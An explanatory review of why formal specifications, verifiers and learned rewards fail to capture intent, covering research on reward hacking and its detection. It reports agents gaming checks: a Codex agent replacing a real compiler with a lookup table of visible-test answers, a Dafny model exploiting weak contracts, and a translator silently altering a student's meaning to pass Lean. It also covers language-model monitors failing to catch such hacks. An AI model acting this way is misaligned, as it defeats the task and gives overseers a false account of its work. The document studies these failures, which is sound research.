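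Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement and model gaps as closed in an open, changing world. People cannot judge every possible behavior in advance, and a model trained to predict their judgments might match all the past ones and still be wrong about a new case. Both gaps can be closed for narrow claims. If people only want an 8-bit adder to give the sum of two numbers modulo 256, the requirement fits on one line and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check. If they also wanted low power consumption, they would have to check again whether the gaps were closed.

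A gap can be small even if nobody can certify that it is closed. The four rules for the sorting function don't forbid it from deleting files, but this omission poses little risk if the developer runs the function without permission to delete files.

### Rice's theorem

Verification has limits even when the rules are right. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, concerns properties of what programs compute, such as sorting every list correctly. Unless every program has the property or none does, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The argument for sorting has four steps:

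1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Take any program A and any input x.
2. Write a program B that runs A on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list by a correct method.
3. If A eventually stops, B sorts correctly. If A runs forever, B never returns a list.
4. The checker's verdict on B would therefore reveal whether A stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine this in every case.

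Agarwal (2026) applies the theorem to AI in *No Certificate for Alignment*. For systems that can run any computation, no procedure can decide whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. For feedforward networks, which pass signals through once without loops, the problem is decidable but NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

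The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the engineers of seL4 did. A checker can also accept only programs that come with a valid proof. It then never approves a program that breaks the contract, but it rejects some that meet it. Similarly, under another of Agarwal's theorems, a tractable procedure that never wrongly approves a system cannot recognize every system that deserves approval.

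Rice's theorem also does not apply when inputs and running time have fixed limits, because a checker could in principle try every input. Questions about how a language model with such limits behaves are therefore decidable. In practice, no checker could try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts.

The theorem assumes a precisely stated property and does not address validation, the question of whether that property is the one people want. It therefore does not show, as some take it to, that no one can check an AI system for alignment with human values. Even a checker that could decide every property of every program, which the theorem rules out, would have accepted the empty-list function under the developer's first rule.

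### Whether a set of rules has a consistent interpretation

Written principles are often ambiguous, so a system has to interpret them before it can follow them. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) studies how hard it is to find a consistent interpretation. In its simplified model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints exclude some combinations. The problem is to decide whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

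Young's example is an AI system with three principles:

- **Be helpful:** do what users request, or serve their best interests.
- **Be honest:** state no falsehoods, or actively correct misconceptions.
- **Protect privacy:** share no data externally, or record no conversations.

A system that does what users request needs a record of the conversation, so it cannot adopt the rule against recording. Correcting misconceptions may go against what users asked for, so a system that does this must serve their best interests.

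Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints. Serving users' best interests is compatible with all four combinations of the other two terms, while doing what they request is compatible with only one. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n terms, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the classes. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than nᵏ for some constant k, where n is the size of the problem. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP, and a polynomial-time method for solving it could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

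The proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a set of ambiguous rules. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, its two values become the term's two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint. A consistent interpretation of the rules exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding one would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

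The result does not show that any particular set of rules is hard to interpret. Each constraint in Young's example links only two terms, and a standard algorithm solves such problems quickly however many terms there are. Small sets of rules are also manageable, since thirty ambiguous terms have about a billion combinations, which a computer can search before the system is deployed.

Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because an adversary will search for inputs that make verification fail. Young sees jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, as analogous. An adversary could add terms and constraints through a prompt, but a jailbreak can also succeed because the model learned a principle badly. Young gives no evidence that known jailbreaks depend on hard searches.

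The result would be much weaker if P equaled NP, because a polynomial-time method would then exist. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but the question is still open, as Quanta Magazine reported on December 3, 2026.

Young also proposes judging systems by their speed, reasoning that NP-hard problems typically need exponential time in the worst case, so a system that replies quickly to a question about complex rules cannot have verified them completely. The argument relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and that assumption is false for 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the algorithms that OpenAI and then Anthropic published in October 2026, which solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The speedup does not extend to every problem in NP.

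The new algorithms make no practical difference to Young's argument. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. A better objection is that a fast reply may rely on earlier work, since developers can look for a consistent interpretation once and give it to the system.

Finding a consistent interpretation also does not show that it is the intended one. In Young's example, five interpretations satisfy the constraints, and they differ on all three terms. Checking whether a given interpretation satisfies the constraints is easy, but the model does not represent whether its author meant it.

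Young therefore defines a further problem, determining whether all valid interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is even harder. When interpretations disagree, Young recommends that the system stop or ask a person. Young also suggests writing principles that depend on one another as little as possible, so that their consistency is easier to check. Young pairs this result with a separate information-theoretic argument that specifications are incomplete in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025).

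### Low average error in a learned reward

Developers often test a learned reward model by comparing its scores with human ratings of answers that were not in its training data. A low average error on this test does not guarantee that a policy trained on the model will be good. Optimization pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, as with the spike in Cross and colleagues' model, even if it is too rare in the test data to affect the average much.

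Suppose that people rate answers from 0 to 10. For 99.9 percent of the test answers, the model's score is off by 0.05. The other 0.1 percent falsely claim that the assistant has checked its work. People who know this rate these answers at 1, but the model scores them at 10. The average error is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 9 ≈ 0.06

This looks excellent on a ten-point scale, but if the best honest answers deserve a 9, a policy that maximizes the model's score will always make the false claim and lose 8 points.

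A low enough average error does give a guarantee if the test data include every kind of answer. Let ε be the average error and p the share of the test data that belongs to the rarest kind, and suppose that the model's error is the same for all answers of one kind. Choosing the kind that the model scores highest can then cost at most

loss ≤ ε / p

The loss cannot exceed the error on the chosen kind plus the error on the best kind. Each error has a weight of at least p in the average, so their sum is at most ε / p. In the example this limit is about 60 points, which is useless on a ten-point scale. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would require an average error of at most 0.001.

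An average error above zero, however small, puts no useful limit on the error for a rare enough kind of answer, and no limit at all on the error for a kind missing from the test data. A language model can write so many different answers that no test set includes every kind.

Retesting the reward model on the trained policy's own answers would expose this failure. All those answers make the false claim, so the average error would rise from 0.06 to 9. This second test works only if the raters can tell that the claim is false.

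### What validation catches and what it costs

People who know what they want can often recognize a semantic violation at once. A developer who gives the sorting function the list 3, 1, 2 and gets nothing back can see that something is wrong without a complete definition of sorting. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often judge a concrete behavior more easily than they state the general rule behind it.

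Examples also make tests that take little effort. A single pair, with input 3, 1, 3 and correct output 1, 3, 3, rules out programs that return an empty list or remove duplicates. The person who writes the pair adds information about intent that the written rules lacked.

The number of examples needed depends on how rare the failure is. If a system defeats its purpose in a share p of cases, and a reviewer recognizes every failure, then n randomly chosen examples include at least one failure with probability

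1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 300 examples gives a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1 percent of cases, but only a 3 percent chance of catching one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some tests hidden until the final evaluation, so that developers and agents cannot fit the program to them. Hidden tests also have to avoid the patterns that a program could exploit in the visible ones. The key-value store would have passed hidden tests that used values from the same predictable generator, but tests with arbitrary values would have exposed the trick.

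Additional automated reviewers can catch ordinary defects and suspicious shortcuts, but they may all miss the same omission if they work from the same incomplete requirements. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people with authority over the requirements to settle ambiguities and judge surprising results. AI agents can help by finding cases where reasonable interpretations of the requirements differ. For instance, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person before it approves its first refund of more than $1,000.

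Verification is very reliable in mathematics, but validation is still necessary. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a search in which an AI agent resolved nine formal statements covering seven problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. One of the others depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one interpretation and proved it under another, and a third interpretation remains open.

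Mathematicians therefore ask for human confirmation. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told a forum for users of the Lean proof checker that an AI system had proved another Erdős problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

The amount of human work depends on what people have to review. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom generated 18 of the 68 formal statements automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one. Lean can then check any number of attempted proofs without further human work. In a project called First Proof, AI systems instead write proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each, and people must repeat that work for every new system. The experts could also judge whether a proof was novel and well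 explained, which Lean does not check.

Reviewing a specification once takes much less work than reviewing every output, but it suits tasks where a short statement covers nearly everything that matters. If an assistant handles refunds or writes software, people also need to check what it does. Krentsel and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the risk and releasing new software to a small group of users first. They also warn that reviewers can come to rely too much on automation and lose the practice they need for difficult cases.

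Human review is most useful as a check when the system is not trained to pass it. If developers reward a system for its reviewers' approval, that approval becomes a proxy for the intended goal. A simulated robot hand trained this way learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

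## Experiments on violations that checks catch and miss

### Programs that meet a weak contract

A proof checker accepts every program that meets the program's contract, so a model trained on the checker's verdicts can earn reward from any weakness in the contract. Tan's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), reports this in a language model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny contract consists of preconditions on a program's inputs and postconditions on its output. Each problem consisted of an English description, a contract and an empty program for the model to fill in.

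Tan trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 618 problems and held back 265 for evaluation. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. To stop the model from rewriting the contract, the scoring software compared the text of the preconditions and postconditions with the originals. It also checked for commands that switch off verification, and a program that failed either check earned 0.

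The average score on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at its best. The thesis's abstract gives this as a rise from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the score includes partial credit. If v is the share of problems that the model solved to Dafny's satisfaction, and every other program at least compiled, then

v + 0.1 × (1 − v) = 0.581

and v is about 0.53. The true share therefore lies between 53 and 58 percent. By the end of training, the score on the training problems had reached 0.75 while the held-out score had slipped to 0.54, which suggests overfitting.

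Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems that the software had logged throughout training. The answers had become short and repetitive. In a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model returned 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly verified the program. In a problem about the area remaining on a farm, the file already contained a helper function with the formula, a × b − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal the helper's output, so the model called the helper.

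Tan calls both programs specification hacking, but only the cowbell program would give its user a useless answer. The farm program would give the right area every time. Its call to the helper defeats only the purpose of the exercise, which was to teach the model to work out programs for itself.

The text comparison could not catch either program, because the model had not changed either contract. Tan also defines a hack rate, the share of verified programs that alter the contract or use a forbidden command. This measure counts both programs as honest successes, so a model could exploit every weak contract in the collection and still have a hack rate of zero.

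Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from weak contracts. For indirect evidence, Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider benchmark on how well the contract matched the description, how much of the answer the contract revealed and how difficult the task was. Of these, 1,149 passed. Tasks from the same source as the original problems did worse than average, with 196 of 677 passing. But the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so a rejected task was not necessarily exploitable.

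When Tan trained the same model on the filtered tasks, the held-out score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. This run drew on a wider range of sources and required a different output format, so the fall from 0.581 does not measure how much hacking the filter removed. The training method may also explain part of it. The method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

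1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts, this is 99 percent when p is 0.5 but only 8 percent when p is 0.01. Removing exploitable tasks made the reward more faithful, but the model earned it less often. In a later run, a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times solved 31 percent of the filtered held-out tasks.

### Contracts that rule out nothing

Developers might address weak contracts by training a model to write better ones. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write contracts for finished Dafny programs. Verification alone is a poor reward for this task because every program meets the postcondition "ensures true".

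Huang and colleagues therefore also reward a contract for excluding wrong outputs. They run the program on an input, record the output and then alter that output. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and the altered outputs include 3, 14 and 100. A contract that requires the result to be at least as large as every item excludes 3 but allows 14 and 100. Also requiring the result to be one of the items excludes 14 and 100.

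The full reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the software can extract a Dafny file from the model's answer
- 0.15 if the file compiles
- 0.30 if Dafny verifies the program against the contract
- up to 0.50 for the share of altered outputs that a verified contract excludes

Under these rules, an empty contract would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. Training could easily settle on empty contracts and be slow to move away from them. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to contracts such as "ensures true". This penalty catches only obviously empty contracts. A postcondition like the one in the cowbell problem is not literally empty, so its weakness has to be detected using the altered outputs.

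Huang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained only on examples. They used programs from a different source than the training data and allowed eight attempts at each. The share of programs with a verified contract rose from 11.2 to 16.8 percent, and the share of altered outputs excluded rose from 21.4 to 27.0 percent. When they removed the reward for verification in a test with a smaller model, its contracts excluded more wrong outputs, but Dafny verified fewer of the contracts than before reinforcement learning. Strictness and provability are both proxies for a good contract, and training sacrificed whichever one the reward left out.

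An altered output counts as wrong only because the program would not produce it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure compares a contract with the program, not with what the program's author intended. If the program were Tan's cowbell solution, the contract with the highest reward would require the result to be 0.

### Software that passes the tests it can see

Most developers rely on tests instead of proofs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of software that AI agents write. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agents received a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the features. In a database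 task, for instance, the visible tests separately checked joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test might require both in one query.

The measure of reward hacking is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, a level that one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the abstract), or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a weak guide to any particular project.

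The most striking failure came in a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent using OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected the version with the higher score on the visible tests, so it kept the lookup program.

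A more typical failure occurred in the database task, where agents wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces could not share information. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare, but they count the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking.

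### Hacking or ordinary bugs

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that this measure combines exploits with ordinary failures. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as earning a reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. The table of stored answers fits that definition, but the disjointed database does not.

Comparing the result with what the agent would otherwise have produced is a more useful test for reward hacking than intent. The boat in CoastRunners had no intentions, and it is still a standard example. When the table replaced the genuine compiler, the visible score rose by 44 points and the held-out score fell by 43, so optimizing the proxy made the result worse. The database agents started from unfinished code, and their work presumably improved on it by either measure. With that code as the baseline,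 the database would not count as hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, although it is incomplete and its test report is misleadingly good.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the causes. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. In the database task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could make the features work together but had no incentive to. These figures are imprecise because the task had only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly moved, so difficulty is a more likely explanation there. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs.

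Optimization pressure still seems to contribute. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers timed each program both in isolation and as part of a full training job. In 73.8 percent of cases, the program became faster in isolation but the job did not. The difference between the success rates for isolated programs and full jobs grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Even in this experiment, many of the changes may have been useless rather than harmful.

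The gap can also appear when nobody optimized for the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests than its developers had used. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The developers' tests contained only valid programs. This is better described as a specification gap that new tests exposed, though Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking too.

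SpecBench's held-out tests cannot cover everything a specification requires, so a small gap does not show that a program is correct. Some of SpecBench's creators also developed AIDE, one of the three methods it compares for managing an agent's attempts. The study does not simply favor AIDE, since it reports that AIDE was the method that selected the table of stored answers.

Kezendirane shows how a more exact test could work. In a small simulated office, an agent had to check deliveries against orders, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. After each run, software replayed the agent's actions, undid any suspected manipulation and recalculated the score. Suppose three agents each process half of the orders correctly but have a visible score of 100 percent:

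| What the agent did | Score after the repair |
|---|---:|
| Processed every order but made mistakes in half | 100% |
| Marked half of the orders complete without processing them | 50% |
| Removed half of the orders from its list | 50% |

Comparing visible and true scores, as SpecBench does, would show the same gap for all three agents. The repair shows that only two inflated their scores, but it requires the designer to know which manipulations to undo, and it cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

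### Using language models to spot hacks

Developers who cannot list every manipulation might ask a language model to look for them. The company Patronus AI built a benchmark, TRACE, to test this. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes its 517 trajectories, step-by-step records of a coding agent working with a user, 249 of which contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 517, following a list of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers checked them.

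The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45 percent when it saw one record at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. The name is misleading, because these figures are not the share of hacks that the model caught. They are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged records that really contain a hack, with recall, the share of hacks that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

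Deshpande and colleagues use the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 score for finding hacks and the F1 score for recognizing clean records. On TRACE's 268 hacked and 249 clean records, a model that caught 35 percent of the hacks and raised no false alarms would have a macro F1 score of 63 percent. Flipping a coin would give about 50 percent, so the score of 45 percent for single records is no better than chance by this measure.

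The benchmark also tests whether models can identify the kind of hack. For hacks that Deshpande and colleagues call syntactic, such as editing a test or writing code that works only for particular test cases, the models' match rates ranged from 0.6 to 0.95. For semantic hacks, such as exploiting leaked information or misusing a tool, they ranged from 0 to 0.4. These rates are also F1 scores and include only hacks that the model had already detected, so a low rate means that the model misidentified the kind of hack. The two labels don't fully match the distinction between breaking a written rule and defeating its purpose. For example, TRACE treats code that works only for the test cases as syntactic, though such code may break no written rule.

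The models often erred by excusing a hack when the user in the record had accepted the result, or when the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering. These patterns may not hold for real hacks, because a language model wrote the records under instructions to make the hacks subtle. Newer models have also replaced all those tested.

Later studies found similar weaknesses, though they used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. In a test for *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 records of agents' work without seeing how the score was produced, and it was right only 36 percent of the time. By majority vote over three verdicts per record, it missed 65 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs. According to Kezendirane, BenchShield's own detector, which uses records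 from the evaluation software, was 96 percent accurate. Much of the evidence for a hack may therefore lie outside the agent's transcript, for example in how the grader handled the agent's files.

Kezendirane's experiments show another way a model can fail. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts at the two kinds of manipulation it was written for. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, caught 9 of them and wrongly flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then introduced a manipulation that neither the rules nor the instructions named, in which the agent completed extra orders outside its task. If the agent had finished two of its four orders, adding two easy ones raised its score from 2/4 to 4/6 without any progress on the task.

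The two-rule program missed this manipulation, as expected. Gemini flagged none of the 25 cases, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. It did no better when the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 but gave false explanations, such as that the agent had removed orders from its list. All 25 cases followed one script, and Gemini used little reasoning, so stronger models might do better. But Gemini clearly could report an action without identifying its effect on the score.

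Models can also help check rules people write in ordinary language. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) translated such rules into forbidden patterns in an agent's activity log. They found that 120 of 402 add-ons for AI agents broke their own safety rules on ordinary requests.

### Theorems that compile but mean something else

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether a formal statement matches its author's intention, because the original statement is usually precise. Mathematicians who use Lean must first translate a theorem into Lean's language. If the translation compiles, Lean can interpret it, but it may still state the wrong theorem.

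In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a separate random sample, the result of this test matched the majority judgment of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

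Every system produced translations that compiled but did not pass. The difference between the two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. It was largest for an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could look up definitions and test its translations in Lean. The agent's translations compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements but passed for only 57.7 percent. Human reviewers examined all 67 of its rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, or 27 percent of those that compiled. Some systems had a small difference because few of their translations compiled.

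One error came from a statement about a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. Such a set must contain the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The textbook takes for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematical library, however, assigns the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that does not have one. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions:

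0 × 0 = 0 and 0⁻¹ = 0

It does not contain the identity matrix, so the translated theorem is false although the original is true. Even the human reviewers disagreed about this translation, scoring it 10, 5 and 2.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the agent's tools. The results show what happens when a system keeps revising its work to satisfy a formal check:

| Tools available | Compiled | Passed | Compiled but did not pass |
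|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| All tools, including draft translations | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Giving the agent error messages nearly tripled the number of translations that passed, but it also increased the number that compiled without passing more than eightfold. With error messages, 83 percent of the agent's translations passed when it finished within two steps, compared with 12 percent when it took 19 or more. Long runs probably involved harder statements, so the extra revisions may not have caused all of the decline.

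*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean to help check it. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented about 2 percent of the correct steps and nearly 19 percent of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error that kept the translation from compiling, such as leaving out an operation needed to multiply two matrices. The software revised the translation until it compiled and silently corrected the mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

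The pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found changes of meaning in 19 percent of translations from graduate-level analysis. The paper gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the requirement that the set be nonempty is false, because an empty set contains no point where the maximum could occur. Nobody can prove a false statement, so a failed proof may reveal this kind of error. A statement that is too weak causes more trouble because it may be easy to prove. Some translations that Zhang and colleagues rejected were true by definition and, like "ensures true", established nothing.

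Automatic tools can search for statements that are trivially true or have counterexamples. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in collections of Lean problems, concludes that finding many of the defects still requires understanding what the statements mean, which these tools cannot do.

Newer models translate much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94 and 96 percent of the textbook statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83 percent for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and attributed only 4 to translation errors. In most of the other cases, the judge had rejected a correct translation or the textbook statement itself was faulty.

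This is what one would expect when the systems improve and the judge does not. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, f the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct translations and misses 10 percent of wrong ones. If 30 percent of the translations are wrong, 79 percent of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent. A check that was informative about older models may therefore produce mostly false alarms on newer models that make fewer errors.

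The review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human judgments, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the total number of errors is unknown. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But one part of the result does not depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent.

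### Hand-written rewards

Researchers found similar faults in hand-written rewards before language models became the main concern. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for reward functions, applied them to published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. One check is whether a reward ranks whole journeys as people would. Suppose a car earns 1 point per meter and loses 100 for a crash. A car that drives 200 meters and then crashes earns 100 points, while a parked car earns none, so the reward ranks the crash higher. A person can find this flaw without training a car, but has to judge that crashing is worse than staying parked.

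Designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the trained agent performs well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works badly with another. When they watched experts design rewards for a simple task, the experts tended to judge how good each action was on its own, although an agent maximizes total reward over time. A reward designed this way can lead an agent to repeat a loop for reward, as the boat did in CoastRunners.

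## The argument that human values are too complex to write down

A better contract would have excluded the cowbell program, and a better reward would have kept the boat in the race. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that human values as a whole can't be specified through such repairs, because they contain more information than people could write into a system by hand. Assessing this argument requires a way to measure how much information an object contains.

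### Description complexity

The description complexity of an object x, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A short loop can print a string that repeats 01 half a million times, so that string's complexity is perhaps a few hundred bits. A string of a million binary digits that records fair coin tosses is just as long, but it almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program is little more than a print instruction followed by the digits.

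Most strings resemble the second one because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a description more than c bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

Conditional description complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read y. Let x be the record of coin tosses and y a copy with one mistake. The program needs only the position of the mistake, which takes about 20 bits, and an instruction to correct it. K(x | y) is then tiny, although K(x) is about a million. A program can also produce y first and then use it to produce x, so

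K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y) + a small overhead

The choice of programming language makes a limited difference. Anyone can write an interpreter, a program in language A that runs programs written in language B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program gives an A program for the same object:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Here c is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same reasoning works in the other direction. An interpreter of 100,000 bits hardly matters for an object of 10 billion bits, but it could matter a great deal for one of 1,000 bits. The constant can also be enormous. A language could have a single command that prints a whole encyclopedia. The encyclopedia would then have a very short description in that language, but any interpreter for the language would have to contain the encyclopedia.

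No program can compute the description complexity of every object. Suppose one could, and it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but a string with that complexity can't be produced by so short a program, which is a contradiction.

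Upper limits on an object's complexity are much easier to find than lower limits, because the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound set of axioms, there is some number of bits such that no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. The claim that human values are complex concerns a lower limit, so it has to rest on plausibility rather than proof.

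### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky considers an AI system that must act well without looking at people any further once its designers have finished it. The goals of such a system, on this view, would have to contain a large amount of data. The argument has five steps:

1. Human values have high description complexity.
2. A specification of a given length can pick out only objects of about that complexity or less.
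3. The specifications that people can write in practice are shorter than that.
4. Practical specifications therefore pick out something other than human values.
5. Under strong optimization, the difference destroys much of what people value.

The last step is the fragility claim, which depends on how far omitted values can fall and whether other values depend on them.

The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly capable AI system could pursue almost any goal, but it doesn't address whether good goals are hard to write down. The complexity argument goes further by claiming that they are. A system built to make as many diamonds as possible would need only a fairly short definition of a diamond. If a good future had an equally short definition, designers could give it to the system and avoid the risk of it pursuing a bad goal.

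The conclusion covers only goals that designers write in directly. In the discussion below the copy of *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky explains that the conclusion sets aside "meta" solutions, such as a system that asks people about ambiguities or one that models what they want.

### Whether values have a simple core

Yudkowsky begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. These values do not seem to reduce to one another. A system that pursued only happiness might promote freedom if it could change the world only slightly, because freedom often makes people happier. A much more powerful system with the same goal could instead keep a vast number of brains at maximum happiness, and would have no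 reason to promote freedom.

The list takes only about 600 characters, but most of the information is in what its words mean. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a designer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI system. The system first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person in a convincing virtual world. The designer objects that relationships should be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the earlier answers did not imply. If a full explanation takes n independent yes-or-no answers, and yes and no are equally likely each time, it needs about n bits.

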